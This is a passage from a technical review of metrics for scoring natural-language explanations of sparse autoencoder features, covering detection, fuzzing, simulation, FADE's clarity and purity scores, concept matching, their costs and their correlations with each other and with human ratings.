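Papers use "detection score" or "interpretability score" for different statistics, and these can differ widely for the same answers. One of them is F1, which combines precision and recall. It is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of that doubled number, the false positives and the false negatives.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
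| Picks three activating texts and one other | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Picks no texts | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Picks all texts | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

For plain yes-or-no answers, AUC equals balanced accuracy if ties count half. With graded answers the two can differ.

Researchers use all of these statistics. EleutherAI reports balanced accuracy, and Karvonen and colleagues report accuracy. Wang and colleagues use the SAEBench score, and their formula is plain accuracy, but in their main text they call it "average precision", which is normally a statistic for ranked lists. Van der Ben and colleagues report AUC for both detection and fuzzing, and compute it over tokens for fuzzing. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 for both, and a version adjusted for how often each feature is active. *C²R* (2026) uses the name "AutoInterp" for a test in which GPT-5-mini predicts whether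 a feature is active on each of 15 unseen texts.

### What the scores cost

Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each. The paper first appeared in October 2024 and gives no date for its prices, which are for models of that year:

| Method | Input tokens per feature | Output tokens per feature | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
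| Detection | 17,000 | 240 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 249 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 5 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding needs about 4,000 input tokens per feature. At $0.13 per million tokens, that comes to about $50 for 100,000 features, less than a tenth of the cost of detection with Llama.

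Detection is cheap because one prompt covers five texts and the answer is only a few tokens long. Of its 17,000 input tokens, 11,900 are repeated material that a provider can store and reuse, which could lower the cost further. The comparison may also understate how much cheaper detection is than simulation. Detection and fuzzing scores were similar with Llama and Claude, but simulation scores were not, so Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing detection on the cheaper model with simulation on the more expensive one. All-at-once simulation would then cost more than 50 times as much as detection.

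EleutherAI's earlier estimate, at prices from 30 July 2024, was $2,540 per million features for detection or fuzzing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using only five texts per feature. Scaled to 100 texts per feature and 100,000 features, it comes to about $5,100, close to the later figure. EleutherAI's total of $8,500 for 1.5 million features also appears to allow for only about five test texts per feature, although its own detection test used 70.

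Even at these prices, few teams score every feature. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used detection and fuzzing with Gemini 2.0 Flash to compare autoencoders trained on groups of neighbouring layers with autoencoders trained on single layers. They scored 64 randomly chosen features per autoencoder, citing the high cost of annotating more.

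## Starting from the concept: generated texts, rated texts and labelled data

In detection, a broad explanation scores well because the non-activating texts seldom include one that fits the explanation. Researchers can also start from a concept, write or find texts that express it, and check whether the feature responds to those texts and to few others. If a feature responds only to "don't stop" and "won't stop", the explanation "stop" does badly on this test, because most texts that a language model writes around the word will contain neither phrase.

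### Clarity, responsiveness and purity

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores to locate the mismatch between a feature and its explanation. Three compare the explanation with the feature's activations. The fourth, faithfulness, is based on what the model writes when researchers change the feature.

Clarity measures whether the explanation is precise enough to produce activating texts. GPT-4o mini reads the explanation and writes texts that express it, in 15 requests per feature. The control texts come from the Pile, a large public collection. The team preferred natural controls because a model told to avoid a concept may write oddly, like a person trying not to think of pink elephants. Each text counts with its strongest activation, a_c for a concept text and a_n for a control text, and the score is the absolute Gini coefficient:

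G = |2 × (number of pairs with a_c > a_n) / (number of all pairs) − 1|

The fraction is the AUC, so G is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. As printed, the formula gives no credit for ties, so a feature that stayed at zero on every text would get a perfect score of |0 − 1| = 1. Ties presumably count half in practice. If they do, and a share s of the generated texts but almost no control texts activate the feature, the AUC is about s + (1 − s)/2 and G is about s. For a rare feature, clarity is therefore roughly the share of generated texts that activate it.

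Responsiveness and purity use natural texts only. The team draws 500 texts per feature, 50 of them with the strongest activations and the rest from four bands of activation strength. GPT-4o mini rates each text 0 if the concept is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if it is clearly present. The team discards the texts rated 1 and computes responsiveness as the Gini coefficient between the texts rated 2 and those rated 0.

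Purity uses the same ratings but concentrates on the strongest activations. Sort the texts by activation and lower a threshold step by step. At step j, let p_j be the share of texts above the threshold that express the concept, and r_j the share of all concept texts found so far. Purity is the average precision:

AP = Σ (r_j − r_{j−1}) p_j

The two scores can differ widely. Suppose 20 of 500 texts express the concept, but the feature's 20 strongest activations fall on texts about something else, with the concept texts next in line. Each concept text outranks 460 of the 480 others, so responsiveness is 0.92. Precision is 1 in 21 at the first concept text and rises to one half at the last, so purity is 0.32. A feature with two unrelated meanings can give scores like these when the explanation names only one of them. The purity expected from random activations also varies, because it is close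 to the share of concept texts in the sample, which is 0.04 here but would be much higher for a common concept.

### The feature labelled "belt"

Puri and colleagues examined a feature that responds to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt. Its explanation was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were both high, but clarity was low because texts about belts do not activate the feature.

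The scores differ because the texts come from different sources. A writer given only the word "belt" will produce texts about trousers, buckles and perhaps seat belts. A rater given the same word sees the texts that activate the feature most strongly, finds "belt" in all of them and marks the concept as present. Texts about ordinary belts would count against the explanation, but a sample chosen by activation strength contains few of them. The natural-text scores therefore have the same weakness as detection with random texts.

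The "stop" feature shows what each score adds. Assume that the 50 strongest texts are the only activating ones in the sample, that 40 of them contain "don't stop" and 10 "won't stop" in no particular order, and that the language model applies the explanation literally. Assume also that generated texts use "stop" as ordinary text does, where one use in 20 activates the feature:

| Explanation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
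|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" (too broad) | 0.05 | about 1 | about 1 |
| "stop" after "don't" (too narrow) | about 1 | 0.98 | about 0.8 |

The broad explanation scores low on clarity, and the narrow one scores low on purity because the strong activations on "won't stop" count as errors. An average of the three scores would hide this difference.

### Low clarity in larger autoencoders

The "belt" pattern turned out to be common. Puri and colleagues scored 1,000 random features from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, using autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google. They found a cluster of features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. The table gives averages for two autoencoder sizes and two sets of explanations, with the model's own neurons for comparison:

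| Scored units | Explanations | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 16,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder, 65,000 features | Puri and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Autoencoder, 16,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Autoencoder, 65,000 features | Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Neurons | Puri and colleagues | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |

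Increasing the number of features from 16,000 to 65,000 lowers every average, and clarity most. Detection scores, by contrast, tend to rise with the number of features, perhaps because random texts contain fewer near misses for rarer features. More specific features lower clarity because an explanation needs more detail before anyone can write an activating text from it. Puri and colleagues similarly suggest that finer features are harder for the explainer to put into words.

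Neurons score higher than features on clarity but lower on purity. This may be partly because most neurons are rarely at exactly zero. A text that nearly fits the concept can raise a neuron's activation slightly, putting it above the activations for many of the comparison texts, while a sparse feature stays at zero.

Much of the low clarity comes from the explanations. On the same 16,000-feature autoencoder, better explanations raised clarity by 0.14, at least as much as moving to the larger autoencoder lowered it. Clarity was also higher with GPT-4o as the explainer (0.61) than with the smallest Llama model (0.39). However, the team had tuned its prompts with the help of FADE, so its explanations had an advantage on these scores.

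### How strict is a generated-text test?

A simpler test gives each explanation a pass or a fail. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate the feature and five neutral ones. They took the feature's highest activation in each sentence. An explanation passes if these values average higher for the first five sentences than for the neutral five.

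The test is easy to pass. If the neutral sentences leave the feature at zero, one weak activation among the five sentences written to fit the explanation is enough. Under the assumptions above, the explanation "stop" would pass 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵), although only one sentence in 20 activates the feature. The prompt makes passing even easier because it calls for literal sentences that contain the explanation's words and neutral sentences unrelated to it. Even so, only 46% of Neuronpedia's explanations passed in a check on 1,080 features from three models. For most of these features, then, sentences written to fit the explanation activated the feature no more than unrelated ones did.

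Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no threshold may oversimplify. They also suspect that longer explanations have an advantage, because more detail gives the writer more chances to include a token that activates the feature.

The choice of pass mark can greatly change how good the same explanations appear. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied two tests to Neuronpedia's explanations of 300 features in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In the test from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, 63% of the explanations passed. The stricter test counts a generated sentence only if it raises the feature's activation above half of its highest recorded value, and 21% of the sentences did. The first figure is a share of explanations and the second a share of sentences, so they would differ somewhat even with the same pass mark.

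More detailed explanations do better on the strict test. For one feature in Llama 3.1 8B, none of the sentences generated from the explanation "references to naval ships and their specifications" passed, while all of those generated from an explanation that mentioned shipbuilding, the Royal Navy and cancelled ships did. He et al. obtained the second explanation by training a model to prefer explanations whose generated texts activate the feature strongly.

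This kind of training also shows how unnatural generated texts can become. For a feature related to the programming language Dart, the trained model's explanation listed several terms from Dart code, and the test sentence packed most of them into one line. The feature's activation reached 135.5, against a recorded maximum of 80.6. This shows that the listed terms can drive the feature, but it is weak evidence of how the feature behaves on text people write.

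FADE's prompt encourages variety and allows texts that never state the concept directly. This suits a feature for irony, but for a feature tied to one word it produces texts without that word, which lowers clarity even if the explanation is right. FADE also compares generated texts with natural ones, so a feature that responds to the style of machine-written prose could gain clarity from that style rather than from the concept.

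### Is the explanation wrong, or does the feature miss texts?

A generated text may fail to activate a feature because the explanation is inaccurate, or because the explanation is accurate but the feature misses some of the texts it should cover. To separate these causes, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left out the explanation. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 texts that activate a feature and asked for ten similar ones. They define the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding an explanation to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some explanations were too general.

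Of 1,347 features that scored high for interpretability in an autoencoder with a million features, only 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. To check that the generated texts were similar to the feature's own examples, the team asked people to compare them. People rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

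So some features miss relevant texts, but at 6% this seems too rare to account for most of the low clarity that Puri and colleagues found. The comparison is loose because the two papers used different autoencoders. Tian and colleagues also kept only features that were reasonably common and still active on shortened texts, which excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature autoencoder and probably favoured simple ones. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew, so some of the drop in clarity between 16,000 and 65,000 features could be due to the features themselves.

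### Anthropic's contrastive and sort evaluations

Features that miss relevant texts also prompted a test at Anthropic. Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, give the example of a "flower" feature that might activate on a description of one kind of flower but not another. In that case, either the feature is not really about flowers or "flower" is too vague a description of it.

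Their contrastive evaluation starts from a list of about 100 concepts, from photosynthesis and sarcasm to unbalanced parentheses in code. For each, Claude writes a sentence that involves the concept and a second one that doesn't but is otherwise as similar as possible. The test uses features that are active on exactly one of the two sentences. Claude sees texts that activate the feature, with the activations of the top tokens, and predicts which of the two sentences activates it. Random guessing would score 50%. One version of the score counts all predictions equally, and another gives more weight to strong activations.

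The prediction comes directly from the examples rather than from a written explanation, so a badly worded explanation can't lower the score. Each pair of sentences also includes a counterexample that differs in little except the concept, which random texts don't provide. But the test leaves out any feature that doesn't activate on either sentence, even if it should have activated on one of them. The list of concepts also limits which features the test can evaluate.

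In the sort evaluation, Claude sees the strongest examples of two features and one further text, and decides which feature the text is more likely to activate. This tests whether a feature's examples have enough in common to predict another one. If the two features are closely related, it can also test whether they are distinguishable. When the team later compared autoencoders, it used randomly selected pairs, which are much easier to tell apart.

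That comparison covered six autoencoder designs, with Claude 3 Haiku making the predictions. The newer designs scored better than the standard one, but the tests could not distinguish them from each other. The team had chosen these measures because they improved along with the autoencoder's training loss, which the team already believed tracked feature quality. The measures' agreement with the loss is therefore not independent evidence that they capture interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues present the work as preliminary, comparable to remarks at a lab meeting.

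*CE-Bench* (2025) scores interpretability without using a language model as a judge. It runs two contrasting stories about the same subject through the model and bases its contrastive score on the feature whose activation differs most between them. This avoids a judge's errors, but a large difference doesn't show that the feature represents what the stories were meant to contrast.

### Matching features to labelled concepts

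If people have already labelled a set of texts or images, no model has to write or rate anything. Researchers treat each feature as a classifier that gives a positive result wherever the feature is active, and compute its F1 score against each label. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) did this for a language model on a single task, with descriptions fixed in advance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea on a larger scale to vision models, using labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as bill shape and breast pattern, and 80 kinds of object in everyday scenes.

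One-to-one matching gives each concept the feature with the highest F1, and averages these scores over the concepts. The result is misleading if several features share a concept. Suppose 100 images show a dog, and four features each respond to a different group of breeds, covering 25 of the images each and nothing else. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so the score for "dog" is only 0.4. In general, a concept divided evenly among m such features gets a score of 2/(m + 1), which is 0.67 for two features and 0.18 for ten. Yet the autoencoder has lost no information about dogs, and each of the four features could have a perfect explanation, in which case detection would give all four a perfect score.

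This is called feature splitting, and it becomes more likely as autoencoders grow. In a related effect, absorption, a general feature does not activate wherever a more specific one does. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that does not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature activates instead. Absorption would also lower clarity, since some of the texts written to express mathematics would be about algebra.

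Klotz and colleagues therefore also match each concept to a small group of features:

1. Choose the feature that best fits the concept, using a version of F1 that favours precision.
2. Set aside the labelled images that it covers.
3. Choose the feature that best fits the remaining ones.
4. Count the group as active wherever at least one member is, and stop when a further feature no longer raises the group's F1. The standard limit is three features.

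In the dog example, three features would reach an F1 of 0.86, and four would reach 1. On the team's data, group matching consistently did better than one-to-one matching. When groups could contain up to 20 features, half of the bird attributes needed five or fewer, and very few needed more than ten.

The rule in step 4 works for a concept that splits into kinds, as dogs do into breeds, but not for the paper's example of a "striped belly", which splits into one feature for stripes and one for bellies. A group that is active on either stripes or a belly would respond to many birds without striped bellies. To recover the concept, the rule would have to require both features to be active at once.

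A larger autoencoder also has more candidate features, so chance alone produces better matches. The team found that the scores of an untrained autoencoder rose steadily with its size, and subtracted them from the trained autoencoder's scores to make sizes comparable. On the bird photographs, the corrected scores peaked at 256, 512 or 2,048 features for three designs, and rose up to the largest size tested, 4,096, for a fourth.

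A feature may match a concept well but respond to something that appears alongside it. In one autoencoder, the top four images for the feature matched to "sports ball" were all of tennis, and one had no visible ball. To catch such cases, the team used an image generator to change one attribute or remove one kind of object in a photograph, then checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. For one of the two vision models, matching on everyday scenes improved with autoencoder size and then levelled off, but the response to these edits weakened in the largest autoencoders of three of the four designs.

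The labels can also be at fault. For "orange upperparts", three of the four top images showed birds with orange plumage on the underparts, and each counted as an error. The features seem to represent orange plumage in general, a clear concept that wasn't on the list. Some labels were wrong, as with a bird whose striped breast the annotators had missed. Klotz and colleagues point out that a feature cannot match a concept that is absent from the annotations. A low matching score therefore shows that the autoencoder's features differ from the annotators' concepts, but not that the features have no clear meaning.

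## Several scores computed on the same explanations

If two scores measure the same quality, explanations that rate highly on one should rate highly on the other. Paulo and colleagues checked this on 800 explanations of features from four layers of Gemma 2 9B, using the autoencoder with 131,000 features per layer. They scored each explanation in five ways, with 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts. Llama 3.1 70B was the scorer for simulation, fuzzing and detection.

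### Five scores in a line

The table gives the Spearman correlations. The Pearson correlations differ from them by at most 0.02.

| | Simulation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 1 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Fuzzing | | 1 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | | 1 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Embedding | | | | 1 | 0.79 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 1 |

In this order, each score correlates most with its neighbours, at 0.71 to 0.79, and less with each step further away. The scores at the two ends, simulation and surprisal, are almost uncorrelated.

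The order reflects how much each test depends on single tokens. Paulo and colleagues argue that simulation is mostly a matter of finding the tokens where the feature is active, and fuzzing tests nearly the same thing. Embedding and surprisal compare the explanation with the text as a whole. Detection also gives one answer per text, but the scorer can base it on a single word if the explanation names one. Fuzzing and detection therefore connect the scores that test tokens with those that test the kind of text.

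Partial correlation shows how much of the link runs through fuzzing. It measures how two scores relate once the part that each shares with a third is removed. For detection and simulation, with fuzzing as the third score, it is

(0.44 − 0.73 × 0.75) / √[(1 − 0.73²)(1 − 0.75²)] ≈ −0.24

Among explanations with similar fuzzing scores, those with higher detection scores tend to have slightly lower simulation scores. Detection and simulation scores have an overall correlation of 0.44 because both correlate with fuzzing scores.

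In the table Paulo and colleagues report, simulation has a lower average correlation with the other scores than surprisal does (0.41 against 0.47), although they describe surprisal as the score that correlates least with the others. Detection has the highest average, 0.63, so a researcher who could compute only one of the five scores would learn most about the other four from detection.

Two scores with a correlation of 0.75 can still order many pairs of explanations differently. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution, they put a random pair of explanations in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, where r is their Pearson correlation. This gives about 77% for fuzzing and simulation, 65% for detection and simulation, and 54% for simulation and surprisal, compared with 50% by chance. The real scores are not exactly normal, so these figures are rough estimates.

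The agreement also depends on which explanations are being scored. In its earlier work on GPT-2, EleutherAI found a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation and the average of detection and fuzzing. But detection and fuzzing did not correlate with each other on explanations written from random activating texts. The scorer's failure on wrongly marked texts in that fuzzing test may be why, since it would have added errors unrelated to the explanations. The later correlation of 0.73 comes from a different model and autoencoder and a larger test, so it doesn't show why the two scores failed to correlate on GPT-2.

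### Four explanations that divide the scores

Paulo and colleagues picked out four explanations with one high and one low score:

| What the explanation describes | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to more information | Fuzzing 0.90 | Detection 0.43 |
| Web addresses with query parameters | Fuzzing 0.97 | Simulation 0.19 |
| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation 0.73 | Embedding 0.43 |
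| Words that connect clauses or indicate movement | Embedding 0.74 | Simulation 0.04 |

The first feature is active on the verb in phrases such as "this is technically correct syntax". In fuzzing, the scorer correctly accepted the marked "is" as a linking verb. A wrong mark would usually fall on another kind of word, which is easy to reject. In detection, the scorer rejected the same texts without marks and accepted others that don't activate the feature, such as one ending in "is better in the long run". Nearly every English sentence contains a linking verb, so the explanation barely helps the scorer choose between texts. The detection score of 0.43 is about two standard errors below chance on 200 texts, so the explanation's description of the tone as often formal or descriptive may have misled the scorer.

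The web address feature is active on only part of each address, and the explanation doesn't specify which part. Fuzzing can't detect this omission because its correct items mark part of a link, while its incorrect items most likely mark words unrelated to links. Knowing that the feature concerns web addresses is enough to tell them apart. The simulator, however, has to predict which part of the address is active. By the square-root rule for explanations that are too broad, a simulator would score 0.19 if it marked about 28 tokens for every active one, which is plausible for long addresses full of symbols.

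In the third case, the feature is active on "plus" in texts about installation costs, potato bread on Anzac Day and an interview with a comics artist. Given the explanation, the simulator predicted activation on "plus" and zero on the other tokens. But the vectors of these texts mostly reflect costs, bread or comics, so they are not close to the vector of an explanation about conjunctions. The low score therefore comes from the scoring method, and the explanation is reasonably good.

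The fourth case is the reverse. Most of the activating texts mention motion, so their vectors are close to that of the explanation, which is about direction and movement. But in a passage where the feature is active on "to close down", the simulator marked "waited" and a later "to" instead. The explanation describes the contexts where the feature tends to occur but gives little information about what triggers it, so it could help someone find texts of this kind but not predict the feature's activations.

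These examples show how the scores can disagree, but not how often they do. They also suggest that comparing fuzzing with simulation, like comparing fuzzing with detection, can help diagnose problems with an explanation. A high fuzzing score with a low simulation score suggests that the explanation identifies a phrase or object without specifying which tokens within it matter.

Explanation scores also conflict with tests on newly generated texts. Tian and colleagues show eight features that scored above 0.9 for interpretability but had a sensitivity of zero, meaning that none of the new texts modelled on a feature's examples activated it. Three of the eight may have failed because the generated texts began with the words meant to activate the feature. Features with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 but an interpretability score of 0.6 or less tended to look interpretable on inspection, which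 suggests that the explanation or the scorer was at fault.

### A stronger simulator

Some disagreement could come from a scorer that is too weak for its task. To test this, Paulo and colleagues repeated the simulation for 100 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Llama. The table shows how the simulation score then correlated with the other four:

| Simulation correlated with | Llama, 800 explanations | Llama, subset of 100 | Claude, same subset |
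|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All four correlations rose, so some of the disagreement was probably simulator error. After the switch to Claude, simulation no longer used the same model as fuzzing and detection, so a shared model can't explain the rise. If anything, the switch should have removed errors the scores had in common. Paulo and colleagues expect that Claude would also have raised the correlations on the full set, but simulation with Claude was too expensive to try.

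The size of the rise suggests that something besides random error changed. Removing random error from one score multiplies all its correlations by the same factor. Going from 0.69 to 0.75 is a factor of 1.09, which would lift detection only from 0.31 to 0.34 and leave surprisal at 0.02, but each correlation rose by 0.06 to 0.08. Claude may have made more use of the surrounding text when predicting activations, which would bring simulation closer to the scores based on whole texts. The pattern could also be chance, because with 100 features a correlation of 0.3 has a standard error of about 0.09. Using the same features for both simulators makes the comparison more precise than that standard error implies, but not precise enough to tell which explanation is right.

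The choice of features affected the correlations at least as much as the choice of simulator. With Llama as the simulator in both cases, the correlations were 0.06 to 0.14 lower on the subset than on all 800 explanations. Even with Claude as the simulator, simulation and surprisal scores correlated at only 0.10. A better simulator makes the scores agree slightly more, but most of the disagreement remains, as one would expect if they measure different things.

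### Simulation against clarity, responsiveness and purity

Unlike these five scores, the clarity score uses new texts that a model writes from the explanation. Puri and colleagues compared simulation with clarity, responsiveness and purity, but on neurons rather than autoencoder features. They drew 1,000 neurons from one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and used the explanations and simulation scores that Choi and colleagues published in 2024. They then compared the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores to the whole sample.

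The selected neurons were only marginally better on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity, which suggests that simulation does not capture what these three scores measure. Many neurons with high simulation scores also responded strongly to texts unrelated to their explanations.

The origin of the explanations probably contributed, because Choi and colleagues had trained their explainer on the descriptions with the best simulation scores. Puri and colleagues think this favoured clarity at the expense of responsiveness and purity. Their own explanations for the same neurons scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. Training on a score also tends to make it a worse measure of quality, because the explainer can learn whatever raises the score, including phrasing that happens to suit the simulator.

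The result may not carry over to autoencoder features. An explanation that covers only one of a neuron's unrelated meanings can predict many activations while purity stays low. This should happen less often with features.

Puri and colleagues report how their scores rank different ways of writing explanations for autoencoder features. They compared their own method with Neuronpedia's explanations and two alternatives that need little compute. One lists words that are unusually frequent in the feature's strongest texts. The other does not use those texts and lists the ten words whose probability the feature raises most in the model's output.

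| Source of the explanation | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Frequent words in the strongest texts | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Words the feature promotes | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The same method ranks first on all three scores, but the order of the others varies. Frequent words rank second on responsiveness but last on purity, and promoted words rank last on clarity but second on purity. Responsiveness and purity use the same texts and ratings, so the difference between them comes entirely from their formulas.

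### Large differences and small ones

Other comparisons of explainers show a similar pattern. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, explanations by Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest explainer, had the lowest median score on fuzzing, detection, embedding and simulation. The top explainer varied by method. Llama 3.1 70B scored highest on fuzzing and Claude on detection, each by 0.01, while explanations written by a person scored highest on embedding and simulation.

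The scores conflicted more clearly over which texts to show the explainer. Explanations written from the texts that activate a feature most strongly had the lowest median scores for fuzzing (0.73, compared with 0.77 for texts spread evenly over activation strengths) and detection (0.72, compared with 0.74), but the highest for embedding (0.70, compared with 0.68). These explanations tend to be shorter and more specific, which probably makes them better search queries for embedding scoring. A team that chose texts using the embedding score alone would therefore pick the ones that produce the lowest fuzzing and detection scores.

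Measures also agree more on large differences than on small ones when researchers rank whole autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) examines many versions of the measures in SAEBench, few of which involve explanations, and excludes those with more noise than signal. Across autoencoders of very different designs, the remaining 30 measures had an average pairwise Spearman correlation of 0.44. Among variants of a single design, called Matryoshka, 17 measures averaged only 0.08. One SAEBench test predicts a label from a few features, and its rankings with one feature and with ten correlated at −0.4. The paper concludes that the benchmark ranks autoencoders reliably only when they are obviously different.

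### Vision autoencoders

The evidence for image models comes from *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026). They trained autoencoders of three designs on three image models and three collections of photographs, and computed seven measures for each of the 27 combinations. One measure adapts the simulation score to images. It divides each image into 16 patches, and a model describes each patch in words. A language model then predicts the feature's activation on each patch from that description and the feature's explanation.

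Most pairs of measures were at most moderately correlated. Only three pairs had a correlation above 0.6 in absolute value, and all three involved the share of active features or the geometry of the decoder directions. The adapted simulation score did not correlate strongly with any other measure.

The most relevant comparison is with the Monosemanticity Score, which also aims to measure interpretability but uses no explanation. It uses a second image model to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. Chiaburu and colleagues report no correlation between this score and the simulation score. Their published averages give a Pearson correlation of about −0.33, which could easily be chance with 27 points. One autoencoder design had the lowest Monosemanticity Score in all nine settings but the highest simulation score in six of them.

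Part of this conflict may come from the formula. Write aᵢ for the feature's activation on image i, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and Sᵢₗ for the similarity of images i and l. With n images, the score as printed is

MS = Σ aᵢ aₗ Sᵢₗ / (n(n − 1))

where the sum runs over all pairs of different images. The formula divides by the number of pairs rather than by their total weight. A feature that is fully active on 1% of the images and zero on the rest can therefore score at most about 0.0001, even if those images are nearly identical. Frequently active features have a large advantage, and the design with the lowest scores is also by far the sparsest. The second image model differed between settings too, which makes scores from different settings harder to compare.

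The two scores also led to opposite conclusions about whether an autoencoder helps. In all four layers tested in one image model, the raw dimensions of the model's activity had a higher Monosemanticity Score than the autoencoder features but a lower simulation score. In the layer with the smallest gap, however, the simulation average excluded 181 raw dimensions because their true and predicted activations were all zero, so that comparison is based on few cases.

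These correlations compare averages for whole autoencoders, while the Gemma correlations compare scores for individual explanations. Two scores could agree well on which features of an autoencoder are clear and still rank autoencoders differently, for instance if one of them tends to be higher for features that activate often.

### A score based on neighbouring features

Mercorio, Pallucchini and colleagues (2025), in *SFAL*, propose a score that needs no language model as judge. It rests on the idea that features with related meanings should tend to be active together. The method has three steps:

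1. Turn every feature's explanation into a vector with an embedding model, and rank the other features by how similar their explanations are.
2. Record which features are active in the same stretches of text, and rank the other features by how strongly their activity correlates with this one's.
3. Compare the two rankings, with most weight on the top places. The score is close to 1 if the same neighbours come first in both.

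For autoencoders on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, this score was generally lower than the fuzzing score, and the two distributions had different shapes. Mercorio and colleagues call it more selective, but a lower score doesn't by itself mean a stricter test, because the two scales aren't comparable. On samples of explanations rated by four experts, it agreed with the ratings about as well as fuzzing did. For Gemma, its Spearman correlation with the ratings was between 0.50 and 0.63, depending on the embedding model, compared with 0.56 for fuzzing. For Llama, it was between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.60 for fuzzing.

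Two scores can correlate similarly with a third measure without correlating closely with each other. If one correlates with the ratings at 0.63 and the other at 0.56, the correlation between them can lie anywhere between −0.29 and almost 1. Mercorio and colleagues don't report that correlation, so the two scores may be high for the same explanations or for largely different ones.

The new score has weaknesses that fuzzing lacks. A verb and its object often occur together without meaning similar things, so their features would be neighbours by activity but have dissimilar explanations. The paper lists this as one source of noise. The score also depends on the explanations of all the other features, so a perfect explanation can score badly if neighbouring features have poor ones. Its main attraction is its low cost. The experiments took two hours on a single graphics processor, whereas fuzzing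 scores for Gemma alone cost about $100.

### Errors that two scores share

Two highly correlated scores rank explanations similarly, but both rankings can be wrong. Simulation, fuzzing and detection all favour the broad "stop" explanation when the random texts contain no counterexamples, so their agreement is not evidence that the explanation is right.

A simple model shows how much a shared error can matter. Suppose that each score is the sum of the explanation's true quality, an error that both scores share, and an error of its own, all unrelated to one another. The correlation between the scores is then

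r = (Q + S) / (Q + S + E)

where Q, S and E are the variances of quality, shared error and separate error. With Q = 3, S = 0 and E = 1, r is 0.75, and each score correlates with true quality at √(3/4), or 0.87. With Q = 1, S = 2 and E = 1, r is also 0.75, but each score correlates with quality at only √(1/4), or 0.5. The correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation fits both cases equally well.

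These two scores could share errors in several ways. In the main study, both used Llama 3.1 70B, so an explanation that Llama misread would do badly on both. If they also used the same sample of texts, an explanation that happened to suit those texts would do well on both. In some evaluation data, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* found cues in how the items were built, and such cues could also raise both scores.

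Errors that two scores do not share lower the correlation between them. The scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested often change a great deal with the choice of texts, which limits how closely any two of them can agree. By contrast, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that one scorer's simulation scores for 49 GPT-2 features correlated at 0.73 between two different sets of texts. Fuzzing and simulation scores correlated about as strongly with each other in Paulo and colleagues' study as these simulation scores did between the two sets.

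## Comparison with human judgement

Two automated scores can agree because they share an error, so researchers also compare scores with people's judgements. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the gold standard and accept a language model as a judge only to the extent that its judgements correlate strongly with people's. But people make mistakes too, and how well their judgements agree with a score depends on the task.

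### Rating explanations against texts

According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI checked in 2023 that people prefer explanations with higher simulation scores. Paulo and colleagues later compared five scores with human ratings. People read an explanation alongside a text and chose a rating:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The explanation is not related to the text |
| 2 | It is vaguely related |
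| 3 | It is incomplete, but present in the text |
| 4 | It describes the activation of the tokens |

The study covered 81 explanations and 700 texts, with at least five texts per explanation. The team averaged the ratings for each explanation and correlated the averages with the automated scores:

| Score | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
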